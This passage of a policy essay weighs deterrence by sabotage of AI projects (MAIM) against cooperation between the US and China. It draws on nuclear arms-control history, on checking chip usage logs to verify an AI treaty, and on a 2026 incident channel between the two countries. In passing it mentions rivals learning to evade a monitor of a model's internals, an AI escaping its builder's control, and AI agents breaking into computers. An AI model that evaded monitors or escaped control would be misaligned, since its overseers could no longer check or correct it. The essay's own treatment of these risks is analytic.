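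He argues that even a superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon, because a state can keep its launch systems off computer networks, and dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to deter an attack. He also argues that China won't notice in time if AI progress is too fast, and has no need to attack if progress is slow enough for it to keep up. A rival could also steal a model instead of sabotaging the project, since with a copy it would no longer be far behind. MAIM therefore depends on a jump in capability large enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to respond.

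Delaney treats whether MAIM is desirable as a separate question, and the answer depends on how much the delay would improve the chance of building a safe superintelligence. Suppose that chance is 80 percent without sabotage and 90 percent with a long joint slowdown, and that a nuclear war would be as bad as losing control. If MAIM starts such a war with probability $w$, it is the better option when $0.9(1-w) > 0.8$, which means $w$ must be below about 11 percent. Someone who thinks the chance of success is only 20 percent without a slowdown and 60 percent with one should accept a risk of war of up to 67 percent. This calculation leaves out how much one would mind a future dominated by the United States, or one shared with China, and Delaney says people also disagree about that.

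The two sides of this question would want opposite policies. A supporter of MAIM would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would not pursue the highest level of security. Someone who wanted the United States to race would protect the data centres and promise severe retaliation for any attack. Delaney recommends that both sides support research on verification and alignment.

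### Alternatives and official attitudes in 2026

Mazarr's early 2026 essay proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each improved its intelligence on the other, kept up in AI development, and made its data centres and society harder to cripple. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which was stable because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, not because both kept threatening one. The strategy Frelinger and Mueller published in April also tries to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

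Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one state could seize control. If he is right, his approach looks much safer than threats of sabotage. But if recursive self-improvement instead gave one state a sudden lead, a promise not to interfere would be worth little, and the other state would have given up preparing the only response that might still work. Mazarr accepts that fear of such a moment could tempt governments to attack. He sees little sign of this so far, and cites reports that Chinese experts view the competition as gradual and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model.

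Public statements from September 2026 don't show which view governments hold. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes President Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to MAIM's assumption about the stakes. Xi Jinping said in July that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. But according to the Carnegie scholar Leia Wang, his government rejects calls to slow down because it sees them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both states. If both governments came to believe that, they would need threats of sabotage mainly to assure each other that neither could cheat and win.

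Amodei's advice shows how far American plans are from MAIM. He wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they have room to slow down safely. China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" disrupt the global governance of AI. Under MAIM, a lead that large would provoke an attack, so a country that wanted to avoid being attacked would have to let its rival stay close behind.

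## How nuclear rivals came to cooperate, and whether AI rivals could

A state that lets its rival stay close behind needs some assurance that the rival won't use the chance to overtake it. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a version of this problem in 1946 and failed to solve it. Over the next four decades they agreed on a hotline for crises, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and limits on their own missiles, though they never trusted each other much. Each agreement followed a change in what the two governments stood to lose or in what they could verify.

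### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations' new atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

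The order of these steps was a serious problem for Moscow. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors and give up its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a completed agreement was worth 10 to the Soviet Union, and that a collapse halfway would cost it 30. If $p$ is the chance of completion, accepting made sense only if

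$$10p > 30(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.75$$

The Americans risked much less, because they would still have had their bombs if the agreement collapsed. Even after disposing of them, they would have known how to build more.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out inspection. At the end of the year the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

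Historians disagree about whether better terms would have helped. Barton Bernstein concluded that neither government would take the risks the other required. David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme suggests that Stalin, who had ordered a crash effort in August 1945, would have wanted his own bomb anyway. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who say the Soviets rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. She also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who blame early Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The United States also tested an atomic bomb at Bikini seventeen days after Baruch's speech, which probably made agreement harder.

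I think Holloway's point is the strongest, and the plan would probably have failed on any terms Washington could have accepted. But nobody offered Stalin a fairer sequence, so the record can't prove it.

### A line for emergencies

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a letter from Khrushchev could take up to twelve hours to reach Kennedy in translation. By the end of the crisis, Moscow was broadcasting its decisions on open radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which was running by the end of August. They used a teleprinter because written text gives each side time to translate and think; the red telephone appears only in films.

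Both sides could benefit from the hotline without giving up a weapon or believing the other's promises. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during a war in which Moscow supported the Arab states. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviets that the American aircraft heading toward the area were going to help the ship. Both sides were better off if the Soviets believed him. A leader could also use the line to bluff, so it helps most when a misunderstanding would hurt both sides.

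In 1971 they went further and promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reason to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Moscow feared a nuclear-armed West Germany above all, and Washington did not want allies who could start a nuclear war on their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty they opened for signature in 1968 lets five states keep their weapons in exchange for a promise to pursue disarmament. The other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

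This treaty locks in an advantage even more openly than Baruch's plan did, yet most of the world joined. Most signatories had no bomb programme close to success, so they had less to give up than the Soviet Union had in 1946. Many wanted a bomb mainly in case a neighbour got one. That makes the choice a stag hunt, which a trustworthy inspector can help to solve by assuring each state that its neighbours aren't building one. American allies could also rely on American protection. India, Israel and Pakistan, which wanted the bomb more, never joined.

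Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. I put more weight on the common interest, because even a superpower that felt safe from its rival would not have wanted more nuclear states.

Mutual vulnerability mattered more for the limits on the superpowers' own missiles. Once both could retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra missiles added very little, while missile defences could weaken retaliation and so tempt an attacker. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the two countries froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences to two sites each.

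### How inspection made cheating visible

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the Soviets refused inspections under SALT I because they feared espionage, so each side relied on satellites. The agreement therefore limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which they could not see. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing within the limits.

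The later treaties allowed on-site inspections. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, and the START treaties that followed, each side declared where its weapons were. The other side could make between 10 and 28 visits a year to check, mostly by counting the weapons and measuring their length. Under New START, inspectors opened the front of a missile and counted the warheads under a soft cover that hid their design. Each side had to use satellites and spies to look for anything undeclared. In the three treaties with the most inspection, Baker finds one allegation of serious secret cheating, an American claim that Russia had developed and tested a missile banned by the INF Treaty.

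The IAEA's inspectors have to check thousands of containers of nuclear material, and they can't measure them all precisely. They make quick measurements of many containers, to catch a large theft from a few, and careful measurements of a random sample, to catch small thefts from many. If someone has tampered with a fraction $f$ of the containers, a careful check of $n$ chosen at random finds at least one with probability of about

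$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a tenth of the containers are affected, 22 checks give a 90 percent chance of detection and 44 give 99 percent. The agency aims for 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive material. A state that cheats gains $B$ if undetected and loses $C$ if caught, so with a 90 percent chance of detection it should comply if $C$ is more than a ninth of $B$.

But counting declared material doesn't detect secret plants. Iraq ran parts of its secret weapons programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited regularly, and Iran, Libya and Syria also built facilities that the original system missed. After Iraq's programme was discovered, the agency negotiated an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take dust samples. The agency still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services. No state is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing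 plant while under the protocol, though few have tested it.

The calculation above also assumes that a country caught violating the treaty faces consequences. The treaty sets no penalties, and the agency can only report a violation to the United Nations and leave the response to governments. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had admitted. It later withdrew from the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

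### When rivals share safety technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States helped rivals make their nuclear weapons and materials safer, comparing cases where it cooperated or failed to cooperate with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, and with China. Hatz reports that Ding found this depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A country can share a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex system requires engineers from both countries to work together for a long time, and each side then risks revealing something it would rather hide.

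Permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised arming, are a good example of this. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. The principle was simple and revealed little about any particular warhead. By the 1990s the locks were much more closely built into the weapons. When China asked for help with them, the United States reportedly refused, because explaining the locks might have taught Chinese engineers about American warheads. A state that receives such a lock also has to worry that the supplier has hidden a way to disable its weapons.

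AI safety methods vary in the same way. Anyone can publish the advice to keep training computers off the internet, and a rival can follow it without help. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity is harder to share, since a rival who understood it might learn how the model works or how to evade the monitor. Ding's result suggests that the United States and China could start by sharing the simple measures, even if they don't trust each other much.

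### Fear without an AI Hiroshima

A disaster can make rivals compete harder, which complicates the common claim that AI rivals will cooperate only after one. Hiroshima caused widespread fear, and Stalin responded by speeding up the Soviet bomb programme. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a crisis hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments at once. Like Hiroshima, a disaster caused by one country's AI could persuade its rival to race harder, especially if the disaster looked like an attack.

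If the Chinese and American governments now share a fear of losing control of AI, they have not shared it for long. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, says Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two sides still agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, which required neither to give up anything it wanted.

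The Trump administration then showed little interest in the subject until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both Washington and Beijing. This demonstration of capability was enough to restart talks without a disaster. But a government that fears a cyberweapon may mainly want one of its own. Fear that an AI system might escape its builder's control would support mutual restraint, though there is still little evidence that Beijing shares that fear.

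### Chips can be counted, software can be copied

Baker makes the most detailed case that inspectors could verify an AI treaty. He wrote the study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, and he limits it to training runs that need very large numbers of specialised chips. Few companies can make the best chips, so inspectors could track these chips from the factory to declared data centres. A mechanism in each chip would record the chip's activity in a log that nobody could alter without leaving traces. Inspectors would visit the data centres to confirm that the chips were there and the mechanisms intact, and would use the logs to check for forbidden training runs.

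The arithmetic for sampling nuclear containers also applies to chips. If a secret run used one percent of a data centre's chips, checking the logs of 230 randomly chosen chips would give a 90 percent chance of catching it, whether the centre held 50,000 chips or 500,000.

States may object that inspectors would steal their secrets, or that the system would cost too much or has no legal precedent. Baker replies that states overcame similar objections to nuclear inspection. The superpowers even told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be about what states accept for nuclear material, or less. All this assumes that engineers first develop a way to read the logs without exposing the owner's data, and that governments set up a limited system they can later strengthen, as they did with the IAEA.

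One objection is that software is easy to copy, so counting chips would not reveal whether someone had copied a trained model. Baker himself says that algorithms and data are harder to track than chips, and that AI has no equivalent of the particles that escape from an enrichment plant and settle in the dust outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. AI researchers have no comparable test to show in advance whether a system will do harm, and methods for examining the inside of a model are too immature to settle disagreements between experts.

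The objection is decisive against some treaties but weak against others. A terrorist with a stolen model may need only a few chips to run it, so counting chips would not help. But a state that wanted to run thousands of copies around the clock for AI research would still need a large data centre. An agreement could therefore limit new training runs and very large-scale use, but not possession of an existing model.

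Such a limit would also have the same flaw as SALT I, which capped launchers while warheads multiplied. Developers with a capped number of chips could still improve their algorithms. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years 10,000 chips could do what takes 80,000 today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and agree on each reduction.

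Secret sites remain a problem, as they were in Iraq. A state could spread smuggled chips over many small data centres, and chips already sold may lack any recording mechanism. I find Baker's case convincing for declared data centres but much less so for a state determined to cheat, at least until developers and intelligence agencies know how small a useful secret project could be.

### How many parties?

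SALT I had two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and each fully controlled its own missiles. An AI agreement could also begin with two countries, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. But private companies build the models, and neither government could promise that its companies would show restraint unless it had the power to inspect and stop them. Published models add to the number of possible developers, because anyone with enough chips can improve on them.

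Critics of nuclear models for AI also object that some countries would be left out. Hatz notes that a club of advanced states controlling the supply of chips could deepen the divide between rich and poor countries, a complaint the Non-Proliferation Treaty has also faced. In "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe tries to answer this objection with a bargain modelled on President Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues go further and revive the idea behind the Baruch Plan, international control of the technology itself. They admit that this has no modern precedent and would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty.

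Either scheme could work for countries far from the frontier, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, because they would gain something by joining. China's position is more like the Soviet Union's in 1946, because it is close enough to catch up and would be asked to accept rules while another country leads. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will never see a plan that locks in one country's lead as fair. The superpowers limited their own missiles only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. If AI follows the same pattern, the American aim of keeping a large lead makes an agreement with China less likely.

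### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have started with the equivalent of the hotline. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a separate channel for "SI incidents". President Trump prefers this term for AI in general, so it covers more than systems far beyond human ability. China's statement the next day called the same arrangements an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026".

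Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first exchange had taken place during trade talks earlier that month. Neither side gave a date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that they also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

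In mid-November the United States and China were apparently still setting up the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. In Ding's terms, such practices are moderately hard to share, because a good test can reveal what a country's own models can do. Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) reported on 12 November that Trump and Xi were expected to meet in Shenzhen the following week. It is unclear from public reports whether the AI exchange due that month took place.

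Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to handle notifications and little else. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects that September's modest results are close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

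Even this modest channel can work only if a government knows when its own country's AI has caused an incident. Governments using the nuclear hotline could take such knowledge for granted. When an American bomber crashed, the Air Force knew whose bomber it was. But OpenAI's security alert about the Hugging Face attack came only after the attack was over. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, Washington might have had nothing to tell Beijing for about a week, and Beijing would have had to decide in the meantime whether it was under attack. Washington would then have needed evidence that the break-in was an accident, since a deliberate attacker would also call it one. Triolo therefore thinks both governments must first require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.
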